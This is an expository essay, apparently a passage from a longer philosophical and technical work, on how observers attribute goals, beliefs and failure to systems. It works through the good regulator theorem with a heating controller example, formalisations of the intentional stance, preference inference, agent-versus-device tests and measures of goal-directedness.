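Papineau can explain this case. Natural selection gave people simple goals, such as warmth, sex and sweet food, whose pursuit usually led to more descendants. Calculating how to leave the most descendants would probably have been too difficult for them. Each desire has its own function, which is to produce the result that people pursue even if they think it leads to nothing further. People who accept that more chocolate will only make them fat still want chocolate, so their desire is for chocolate rather than descendants.

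We cannot apply this test to the frog. Snapping helped its ancestors to hit flies, swallow them, digest them, survive and breed, and each result contributed to the next. To find out which result the frog wants, we would have to see which one it still pursued when it no longer expected the later ones. But the frog seems to have no such expectations.

The objection is weaker when an animal's own learning has shaped its behavior. A rat that learned to press a lever because pressing brought food has a habit that its own experience selected, and it can find out when the food is no longer worth having. The frog inherited its snap. When the frog swallows a pellet, the snap has failed to perform its function, but this alone does not show that the frog has failed to get something it wanted.

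## A heating controller and a doorstop: success defined first, beliefs derived from it

An engineer can define failure for a heating controller by writing down a standard, such as that the room must stay between 18 and 21 degrees. Unlike with the frog, she doesn't need to know the controller's history. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a system can keep to such a standard, an observer can work out beliefs for it from the standard and from how the system and its surroundings behave.

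### The theorem of 1970

Their result revises a well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, begin by separating good outcomes from the rest. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant, and the good outcomes are those in which he hits it. He regulates well if he hits the bird however its angle, the wind and the light vary.

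For their proof, however, they switch to another standard, under which the best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable. They measure predictability by entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and higher when probability is spread over several. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) mentions a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F. Nobody would want this thermostat, but it does very well by this standard.

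In the proof, Conant and Ashby suppose that a regulator sometimes responds to the same situation in two ways that lead to different outcomes. The regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it is not the best regulator. The best regulator might still vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". Without this variation, the state of the system completely determines the response, and they call the regulator a model of the system.

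This is a very weak sense of "model". Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putt. A putter fixed at 63 degrees meets the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't model the position of the hole or anything else. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system. The title of the 1970 paper also overstates the result, since the theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators.

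Control theorists later proved more rigorous results, known as the internal model principle, but these need further assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which the controller must eventually bring the whole system into the target states from every starting point and keep it there. The controller must also observe the full state of the equipment it controls, and few animals can observe their surroundings that well.

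### Good sets and regulating sets

Virgo and colleagues drop entropy and go back to the idea of good states. They describe an agent by a set X of internal states and two rules, r and u, and its environment by a set Y of states and a rule, e. At each step, r gives the agent's action in its current state. Then e takes that action and the environment's current state and gives the environment's next state and a sensor reading. Once the agent has received the reading, u gives its next state.

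Suppose the agent is a heating controller with two states, "on" and "off". The environment is a room whose temperature is a whole number of degrees. The temperature rises by 1 degree at each step while the controller is on, and falls by 1 degree while it is off. The controller then switches on if the new temperature is 18 or less, switches off if it is 21 or more, and otherwise stays as it is. Its sensor needs to give only three readings: "cold" for 18 or less, "hot" for 21 or more, and "middle" for 19 or 20.

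The good set, G, contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as satisfactory. Here it contains each controller state paired with every temperature from 18 to 21. Because G contains pairs, it can also define success for an animal that regulates itself. For example, we could define G by the animal's body temperature, regardless of the weather.

It is not enough for the room to be at a good temperature now, because it may not stay there. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set, R, as a set of pairs that meets three conditions:

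1. R is not empty.
2. Every pair in R is also in G.
3. If the system is in R at one step, it is in R at the next, so it never leaves.

The agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists. This condition is easier to satisfy than the one Baltieri and colleagues examine, because the system has to succeed from only some starting points.

If the controller starts on at 18 degrees, the temperature rises to 19, then 20, then 21, and the controller switches off. The temperature then falls to 20, 19 and 18, the controller switches on again, and the loop repeats for ever. The loop contains six pairs of controller state and temperature: "on" with 18, 19 and 20, and "off" with 19, 20 and 21. Together they form a regulating set.

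G contains two other pairs, but neither can belong to R, because the temperature rises to 22 if the controller is on at 21 and falls to 17 if it is off at 18. The loop is therefore the largest regulating set. It is also the only one, since a set containing only some of its pairs would not meet the third condition.

### Reading off the beliefs

The observer can now attribute beliefs to the controller. The belief map ψ assigns to each agent state x the set of all environment states y such that (x, y) is in R. The controller "believes" that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20 when it is on, and 19, 20 or 21 when it is off.

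The normative map, φ, similarly uses G to assign each agent state x a set φ(x), the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal while it is in x. For this controller, that set is 18 to 21 in both states.

We could attach any list of temperatures to a switch as its beliefs, so Virgo and colleagues require the attributed beliefs to change in a reasonable way. They imagine a person who knows that the environment is in one of a set of states, takes an action and receives a reading. She works out which states could come next and keeps those that fit the reading. She may then forget some of what she has learned, which enlarges the set, but she may not exclude a state that is still possible. A belief map is consistent if the agent's attributed beliefs always change as this person's could.

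The controller passes the test.

| Belief before the step | Possible next temperatures | Reading | Temperatures that fit | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On: 18, 19 or 20 | 19, 20 or 21 | Middle | 19 or 20 | On: 18, 19 or 20 |
| On: 18, 19 or 20 | 19, 20 or 21 | Hot | 21 | Off: 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off: 19, 20 or 21 | 18, 19 or 20 | Middle | 19 or 20 | Off: 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off: 19, 20 or 21 | 18, 19 or 20 | Cold | 18 | On: 18, 19 or 20 |

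In every row, the new belief includes all the temperatures that fit the reading and at least one that the reading ruled out, so the controller loses information at every step. After a "hot" reading, the person would know the temperature was exactly 21, but a controller with two states cannot store that.

The table leaves out a "cold" reading while the controller is on and a "hot" reading while it is off. The attributed beliefs imply that neither can happen, and the consistency condition doesn't restrict what the agent believes after a reading it considers impossible.

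### Why the theorem holds

Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if its belief map is consistent, its beliefs always imply that its goal is satisfied, and its beliefs are not contradictory in at least one state. They show that an agent is a good regulator, with sets G and R, if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with the corresponding maps φ and ψ and has a correct model of how its environment works. They prove this by matching the conditions on R with the conditions on the maps.

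1. **R is never left if and only if ψ is consistent.** If R is never left, then whenever the environment is in a state that the agent considers possible, its next state is one that the agent will consider possible after updating. This holds for each reading separately, so the updated belief includes every state that fits the reading, as consistency requires. The same reasoning works in reverse.
2. **R is not empty if and only if ψ(x) is not empty for some x.** R contains a pair exactly when some agent state has at least one environment state assigned to it.
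3. **R lies inside G if and only if ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x.** Both say that every environment state the agent considers possible would satisfy its goal.

The proof is short because the two maps are R and G written in another form. The beliefs' consistency follows from the controller's ability to keep the room within the range, so it is not a further discovery about the controller.

### An error before a failure

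Suppose someone starts the controller in the "off" state at 18 degrees. The room is still at a good temperature, so the controller has not failed. But when it is off, it "believes" the temperature is 19, 20 or 21, which is false. One step later, the temperature drops to 17 and the controller fails.

The sensor now reads "cold", and the controller switches on. The imagined person would expect 18, 19 or 20 after one step of cooling, so she would take the reading to mean 18. She would be wrong, but the reading would not surprise her. At the next step the temperature rises to 18, the controller's belief becomes true, and the system enters the loop. It reaches the loop from any starting temperature, so it also meets the stronger condition that Baltieri and colleagues examine.

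On this theory, a failure always involves an error, because the agent's goal is satisfied whenever its belief is true (the third part of the proof). The system can be in error without failing immediately, as the first step of the example shows. But if the observer uses the largest regulating set, which contains every starting point from which the system would stay in G forever, an error means that the system will eventually fail unless something interferes.

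This is very close to Whyte's version of success semantics, in which a belief's truth guarantees success, and it has a similar problem with obstacles. Suppose we count the furnace as part of the environment, and a worn part in it is going to break next winter. The room will then get too cold, so the present state of the room and furnace can't belong to any regulating set. The controller must therefore "believe" that the furnace works now and will never stop working. On this account, the thermostat with a dead furnace that we discussed earlier has made an error and hasn't only been unlucky, but this is only because its belief excludes every possible obstacle.

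The theory also doesn't allow for lapses, because a subjective good regulator always does something that will keep its goal satisfied if its beliefs are true. If the switch jams, the controller no longer follows the same rules, and the observer has to interpret it again as a different agent.

### Changing the goal

An observer could choose a different range of good temperatures for the same controller in the same room. The table shows the largest regulating set for four such ranges, and what each implies about a controller that starts off at 18.

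| Good temperatures | "On" goes with | "Off" goes with | Off at 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 20 | None | None | No beliefs to assess |
| 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 | 19 to 21 | Belief false; fails at the next step |
| 17 to 22 | 17 to 21 | 18 to 22 | Belief true; never fails |
| Every temperature | Every temperature | Every temperature | Belief true; cannot fail |

No regulating set exists for 19 to 20 degrees, because the temperature soon leaves that range wherever it starts, so by this criterion the observer can't attribute this goal to the controller. Nor can the observer attribute the perverse goal we considered earlier, keeping the room uncomfortable. If the good temperatures are those below 18 or above 21, the system always leaves them and settles in the loop.

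These goals are ruled out only if the controller has a correct model of the room. Virgo and colleagues also allow an observer to attribute a mistaken model to an agent, which makes the goal of 19 to 20 possible again. Suppose the controller is taken to believe that the temperature never changes and is always either 19 or 20. Its beliefs then imply that its goal is satisfied and always will be. A reading of 21 is impossible according to those beliefs, so the consistency condition doesn't restrict how the controller should respond to it. This interpretation meets every condition in the definition of a subjective good regulator, although, as with the drowned wasp, it relies on a strange belief to defend a very implausible goal.

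If every temperature is good, the controller cannot fail, and the largest regulating set gives it the useless belief that the temperature could be anything. The observer may instead use the original loop of six pairs, which is still a regulating set. A controller that is off at 18 then has a false belief, but it still does not fail. So the controller's beliefs depend on both the goal and the observer's choice of regulating set.

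### Success without prior beliefs

We needed only the list of good temperatures and the rules for the switch and the room to decide whether the controller succeeds. We worked out its beliefs afterwards, so the circularity problem does not arise. Even its belief before each reading comes from R and involves no probabilities.

The theorem is an "if and only if" result, so an observer could also work in the opposite order, starting with the belief map and the normative map and deriving R and G from them. We can avoid circularity by choosing G without mentioning beliefs.

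Two of the authors had earlier worked with Bayesian beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, assign a probability distribution to each state of a machine and require these distributions to change according to Bayes' rule. For instance, they interpret one machine as working out how biased a coin is from a series of tosses. Such a machine only draws conclusions and has no goal.

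*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the state of its surroundings but receives readings that are evidence about it. Each action brings a reward that depends on the hidden state, and the agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An observer may interpret a machine as solving such a problem if the beliefs attributed to it follow Bayes' rule and it always takes the best action given those beliefs.

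One example has two hidden states, two possible readings and two actions. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the first hidden state is the true one. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. If it starts at 0.5 and receives reading 2, its update rule gives 0.12, exactly what Bayes' rule gives. After another reading of 2, the number falls to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1.

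Here the observer proposes the hidden states, probabilities and rewards together, then checks whether the machine's workings fit them. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. Biehl and Virgo stress that the beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so a machine with a wrong model could pass the test and still do badly in its environment. The 2025 theorem starts from the actual interaction between agent and environment, which makes it better suited to defining failure.

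The Bayesian version handles chance better, as in the earlier example of a die bet. In the 2025 theory, a system succeeds only if it always stays in the good set, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their result to systems that involve chance.

### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop keeps a door open without sensing or doing anything. We can treat it as an agent with only one internal state, one action and one sensor reading. If there are states of the door and its surroundings from which the door will stay open, they form a regulating set, so the doorstop is a good regulator. It must then have the belief that the door and its surroundings are in one of those states. This belief never changes, because the doorstop has no second internal state that could correspond to a different belief.

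Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the model trivial. The environment and the set of states in which the door stays open may both be complicated, but nothing about the doorstop varies with them. They do not think anyone has to take the interpretation seriously. Their theorem therefore does not support Conant and Ashby's advice to start designing a regulator by building a model.

At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects until only the culprit is left. Her beliefs change with what she finds and affect where she looks next. They call her highly "intertwined" with her environment because she solves the case through complex feedback between what is in her head and what is outside it. They think many systems fall between the doorstop and the detective, but do not offer a way to measure how intertwined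 a system is.

The heating controller is much closer to the doorstop. It has two beliefs, which differ only in that one includes 18 and the other 21. Under Bennett's unity condition it would have none, because one rule about its switch explains everything it does.

Thobani's criticism of the earlier theorems suggests a stricter test, since in his view a real model must make predictions that an agent can use. He describes a bicycle with a suspension spring whose length always corresponds to the height of the ground. The spring meets the formal definition of a model, but only because the ground keeps pressing on it. Nothing uses its length to predict the ground ahead.

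We could apply this test by fixing the controller's sensor at "middle" just after the controller switches on at 18 degrees. A controller that used a model of the room could count three steps and switch off at 21. Ours would stay on, and the room would keep getting hotter. Only the observer can use the attributed beliefs to predict the temperature.

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator does have to store something worth calling a model. It receives some information now and more later, and must then choose the best possible action using both. Storing information takes resources, so it keeps no more than it needs. The later information determines which of many tasks it faces, and the tasks vary enough that any difference in what it should believe about its surroundings would matter for at least one of them. He proves that such a regulator must store exactly the probabilities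 that Bayes' rule gives for the state of its surroundings.

The controller has only one task, so it needs to store far less information. A honey bee that uses the same information to fly to the nectar and back home comes a little closer to Wentworth's conditions.

### Who sets the standard

An obvious objection is that the observer, by choosing G, supplies the whole standard of success. The controller that is off at 18 is in error if the observer chooses 18 to 21 but not if the observer chooses 17 to 22, even though the controller and the room are the same in both cases. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They say an observer must choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. In their view, the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

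The observer's choice is limited, however, because our system always ends up in the same loop, and every regulating set must contain that loop. If the controller has a correct model of the room, its good temperatures must include 18, 19, 20 and 21, though the observer can allow others as well. Once the observer has chosen a standard, the controller and the room determine whether the system keeps to it.

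To say that the controller has failed, we need a standard that doesn't come from what it does. If we defined its goal as the narrowest range it can maintain, we would be inferring the goal from where the system ends up, which gave the wrong answer about moths and lamps. Suppose the controller's sensor reads 5 degrees too high. It would then keep the room between 13 and 16 degrees, and by that definition it would be succeeding, even though the room would be too cold for its owner.

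Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to do without the observer. We could study every possible way of dividing a system into agent and environment, with every goal that fits, or score the choices and prefer the best. We could also borrow from biology and define the good states as those in which the system still exists.

The biological option doesn't help with our controller, which would survive in a freezing room. It seems more promising for animals, but if the good states are those in which the animal is alive, every animal eventually leaves them, so there is no regulating set and no animal is a good regulator. We could avoid this by counting every state after a certain date as good, but somebody would have to choose the date.

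Virgo and colleagues say that an observer might also take G from a designer's specification, or use it to stand in for what a biologist knows or suspects about an organism's evolutionary history. The theorem can then be combined with other anchors. If biologists agreed that the frog's goal was to get food, they could use the theorem to work out what it believes, provided they could describe the frog and the pond precisely enough. If they disagreed about whether its goal was food or small dark moving things, they might derive two different sets of beliefs for the frog, but they could not use the theorem to decide which goal was right.

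## A robot known only by its behaviour: why many goals and beliefs fit

An observer could work out the heating controller's beliefs only by knowing how its switch worked, how the room responded and which temperatures counted as good. McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows only how a robot behaves. Somebody else designed the robot, for a purpose she may not know. She knows what it would do after every possible sequence of sensor readings, or how likely each action would be if it acts partly by chance. No real observer will ever know this much, so if she can't tell what the robot's goal is, nobody could find out just by watching it.

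### An imagined world with a success signal

The theorist interprets the robot by imagining a world for it to act in. At each step, this world responds to the robot's actions with a sensor reading and a signal that shows whether the robot has succeeded. The robot never receives the success signal, so it may keep trying after it has succeeded.

McGregor and colleagues call the imagined world and its success signal a teleo-environment. The imagined world represents what the robot believes about its surroundings, and the signal represents what the robot wants. The robot's real surroundings may be quite different from the imagined ones.

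The robot's behaviour is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other behaviour is more likely to succeed at least once. The theorist can then consistently treat the robot as a perfectly rational agent with those beliefs and that goal. This standard is much stricter than Cherniak's, so we might expect few robots to meet it.

Every robot meets this standard for some imagined world. In a world where success is impossible, every behaviour has zero probability of success, so whatever the robot does is optimal. This interpretation is trivial because it would fit a stone just as well.

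To exclude such cases, the theorist could look for a world in which the robot's behaviour is the only optimal one. Anyone who knew the robot's goal and beliefs could then predict exactly what it would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a world exists if and only if the robot is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing after the same history.

A robot that acts partly by chance can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start to choose between two fixed routines. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so one of the routines must do at least as well as the robot.

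### Do exactly this or lose everything

For the deterministic case, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show how to build the required world in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. For example, a robot might have a green button and a red button and always press green. In the imagined world, each step brings success with probability 3/4, as long as the robot has pressed green at every earlier step. If it ever presses red, the world enters a state they call "doom", in which success never happens again.

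A robot that always presses green is certain to succeed eventually. The probability that it has not yet succeeded is 1/4 after one step, 1/16 after two, 1/64 after three, and so on towards zero. If a robot presses red at the first step, its only chance of success is that step's 3/4. If it first presses red at the second step, its overall chance is 15/16. Any robot that might ever press red has some chance of never succeeding, so always pressing green is the only optimal behaviour.

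The recipe works equally well for a robot that presses the buttons in a senseless pattern, because it copies the robot's behaviour into the goal. The theorist then says that the robot believes it must do exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would often, if ever, be useful. But their definition allows it, and they offer no way to rank it below a more sensible interpretation. Many other worlds, some very different, may also make the same behaviour uniquely optimal.

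For every deterministic system, there is some goal and some set of beliefs that would lead a perfectly rational agent to behave in the same way. This makes it hard to identify agents by their behaviour alone.

### Acting as if success had not happened

As the robot acts and receives readings, the theorist uses Bayes' rule to revise the beliefs she attributes to it, based on what it has done and sensed. McGregor and colleagues show that she must generally also revise them as if the robot had learned that it has not succeeded yet, even though it gets no such information and may in fact have succeeded.

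In their example, the robot succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X. Otherwise it enters situation Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The robot's sensors can't tell X from Y.

The robot should act as if it were certain to be in Y, even though Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that it is in X, which alone seems to favour A. Its goal is to succeed at least once, and if it is in X, it has already done so. Its choice therefore matters only in Y, where B brings success and A achieves nothing. Overall, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 if it chooses B and 0.9 if it chooses A.

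The theorist can keep the ordinary form of Bayes' rule if she changes the imagined world so that success can happen only once. This does not affect any behaviour's chance of succeeding at least once, so the robot is still optimal. Under this interpretation, after the first step the robot believes with probability 0.9 that it is in X, where nothing it does can help, and B is still the right choice. Under the earlier interpretation, the robot is certain that it is in Y. The two interpretations predict the same behaviour but give the robot very different beliefs about where it is.

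### A maximiser, a minimiser and a habit

McGregor and colleagues assume that the robot is perfectly rational and choose its beliefs to suit its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) instead treat the surroundings as known and allow the agent to be irrational. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour.

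Suppose the green button turns on a lamp and the red button leaves it off. The robot always presses green. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, three simple explanations fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | Score for green | Score for red | How the robot chooses | When the lamp comes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher score | It succeeds |
| Minimiser of the opposite reward | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower score | It fails |
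| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Presses green whatever the scores | It neither succeeds nor fails |

The maximiser gets the best result available, while the minimiser loses a point it could have kept by pressing red. The theorist already knows everything the robot would do, so she can't choose between these explanations by watching it longer.

Cherniak's condition rules out the minimiser because every press it makes is a lapse. But the condition allows a robot that wants the lamp off and wrongly believes that pressing the green button will keep it off. Requiring perfect rationality would not exclude this robot either.

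Preferring the simplest explanation does not help to decide whether the robot wants the lamp on or off. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. A program for the minimiser needs little more than the maximiser's program and two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour leads to the wrong one. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the three trivial ones in the table contain hardly any more. A realistic explanation is longer because it must also describe where the person's choices go wrong, and by how much. In one experiment, for example, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed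 stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture. A program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was the shortest. The argument about the minus signs is more secure, because any reasonable language can reverse a sign with very little code.

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also conclude that people can't have learned these assumptions just by observing one another. Minimal rationality would be one such assumption, but it isn't enough by itself.

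### Being charitable to a robot

David Lewis proposed further assumptions in his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined that we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl and had to work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Lewis's rationalisation principle requires the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl to give him good reasons for what he does. The principle of charity requires them to be roughly what Karl ought to believe and want, given his evidence and upbringing. In practice, we ask what we would believe and want if we had lived his life.

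These principles rule out several of the stranger interpretations of the robot. The minimiser has no good reason to press green. A robot that wants the lamp off has seen it come on after every press, so by now it ought to have noticed what the green button does. The robot that fears doom has never had evidence that pressing red would ruin its chances.

But charity gives less guidance about what a robot ought to want. We can imagine growing up as Karl did, but a robot with two buttons has had no upbringing. If the theorist assumes it wants the lamp on because people usually like light, she is attributing her own purposes to it, as Searle said people do with thermostats. Its designer may have built it to keep a darkroom dark and connected the buttons the wrong way round.

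Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations satisfied all his principles perfectly, this would show that we had not yet found all the principles. That may be true of Karl, but the theorist still doesn't know which principle she is missing.

### Agents and devices

The theorist might first ask whether it is worth attributing a goal to the robot. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. A device description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. They start by giving both kinds of description equal probability, then use Bayes' rule to see which better predicts what the system does.

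They tested this on a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose each move based on what was in front of it and its previous move, which allows more than 100 trillion rules. Described as an agent, it was trying to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made a wrong move. The odds below follow from their results.

| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
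|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle's slow trip to the blue balloon shows that a system can be an agent without being efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle that reached it was probably heading for it.

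This method also explains why people disagree about thermostats. A description of the switch and a description of the goal, like Bennett's, are about equally simple, so neither has much advantage. By contrast, a mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a very long list of numbers, while the network's goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

But the verdict depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Orseau and colleagues' method strongly favoured describing the triangle as an agent if agents could change goals along the way, but as a device if they could not, even though its moves were the same. Running in circles might also have looked like an agent's behaviour if their list of goals had included it.

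McGregor and colleagues object that this method works only if the observer has already decided which agents and devices are possible. Without such a limit, the observer would have to consider a robot whose goal is to do exactly what it does. Orseau and colleagues also warn that, under one way of weighing descriptions by their complexity, everything might look like an agent. To avoid this, they count the complexity of a goal more heavily, but the observer then has to decide how heavily.

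### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how goal-directed a system is by how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is pursuing a particular goal than if we guess at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The observer takes three steps to calculate the mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese.

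1. For each possible rate of success, find the behaviour that achieves this rate and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and how well it pursues it.
2. Choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts the mouse, and take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse actually does. Here the best prediction is that the mouse walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which gives −0.50.
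3. Subtract the result for random guessing, which is −0.69.

The mouse therefore scores 0.19. If it always walked towards the cheese, it would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that chose at random would score zero. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a stone doesn't count as pursuing good weather.

But a mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and explain that their measure shows how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They suggest that an observer who dislikes this could give a negative score to any behaviour that does worse than chance.

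A negative score would distinguish a mouse that doesn't get cheese from one that does, but it would not show why the first mouse goes without it. Suppose a fan blows the smell across the cage, so that a hungry mouse always goes to the wrong side. It would get the same negative score as a mouse that hates cheese. The measure compares the goal with what happens, so it doesn't distinguish not wanting cheese from having a false belief about where it is.

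The observer also has to decide which outcomes a goal can be about. If the robot's goal could be to press particular buttons, any deterministic robot would get the highest score for the goal of pressing exactly the buttons it presses.

Another problem is that a system may want to do something and be bad at it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a language model does on a task, such as building a tower of blocks, with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities. A model that measures blocks badly can still get full marks for goal-directedness if it builds the best tower it can. This comparison would help with the weak chess player, who seemed to want to lose. But the experimenters set the task, so they measure how fully the model pursues a goal they have given it and don't try to discover an unknown one.

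*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Although the observer's choice of model is subjective, how well that model fits the system is a matter of fact. Anyone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese and watches it for long enough will get a score of about 0.19.

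### Opening the robot

The theorist could learn more by looking inside the robot. Suppose she finds a wire for each button and a circuit that presses the button whose wire has the higher voltage. When she raises the voltage on the red wire, the robot presses red. This rules out the fixed habit, much as changing what a rat wants can show that it isn't pressing a lever out of habit.

But a circuit with the same wires and voltages could still belong to the maximiser or the minimiser. The robot picks the button it likes best if a high voltage means that it values a button, and the one it likes least if a high voltage means that it dislikes a button. To decide between these interpretations, the theorist needs to know something else about the voltages, such as how the robot learns them or what the designer meant them to represent.

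*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the related difficulty that anyone searching a system's internal states for a goal has to look for something nobody has specified. McGregor and colleagues also note that when an observer can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs, the observer can do so in more than one way.

Knowing the robot's limits might help more. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never turns off, he stays on the motorway. His best plan is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which gives him a 1/4 chance of passing the first exit and taking the second.

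A theorist who didn't know that the driver has no memory could not find any goal for which his random behaviour was uniquely optimal. If she does know, she can explain the behaviour as the only optimal one for such a driver, but she can't revise his beliefs from one exit to the next in the way that worked for the robot in X or Y. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this may help to show which interpretations are better, though they say they have only begun to study them.

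### What has not reached the system

An observer who hasn't looked inside a system may still know what information could have reached it. This is why McGregor and Chrisley think an observer who predicts a system's behaviour from its goals must sometimes also attribute something like beliefs to it.

They imagine a scientist who has no concept of a mind. She releases a ball down a rugged slope, and within five seconds it drops from one of two chutes. A small blob that can move is on the floor below. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob ends up directly beneath the chute the ball comes out of. The scientist knows where the blob starts and its maximum speed.

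From this, she can work out where the blob will be after three seconds. If it will end up under the left chute and can move only so fast, it must be on the left side of the floor by then. She doesn't need to attribute any beliefs to the blob. In principle she could predict its position from how she released the ball, but the slope is so uneven that the settings that send the ball left form no obvious pattern. It is much simpler to say that the blob ends up where the ball does.

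Now suppose the slope is inside a lead-lined box, which closes soon after she releases the ball. The ball is heading for the left chute, but once the box closes, she switches on a magnet inside it that diverts the ball to the right. If she predicts the blob's movements only from where it usually ends up, she will expect it to go right.

But as far as she knows, nothing about the magnet can affect the blob outside the box until the ball drops, so until then the blob must go left, as it would have done without the magnet. To predict this, she has to ask which movements would have taken the blob to the ball in an ordinary trial. The ordinary trial serves as a belief, which is false here, and being under the ball serves as a goal.

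The argument shows when an observer needs to allow for false beliefs, but McGregor and Chrisley don't claim that the blob really has any. If the box stayed open and the blob could follow the ball all the way down, an observer might be able to predict the blob's behaviour from its goal alone.

The argument also slightly limits which beliefs the scientist can attribute to the blob. She can't say that it knows about the magnet, because that information has not reached it. But she could still say that the blob wants to avoid the ball and always expects the ball to come out of the other chute, even though this belief would be false in more than nine trials out of ten.

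McGregor and Chrisley's account excludes this interpretation because it defines the blob's belief as whatever is most typical, given the information that has reached the blob. In a typical trial, a ball that sets off towards the left chute comes out on the left. But the account also defines the blob's goal based on where the blob typically ends up, so it would still imply that moths want to be at lamps.
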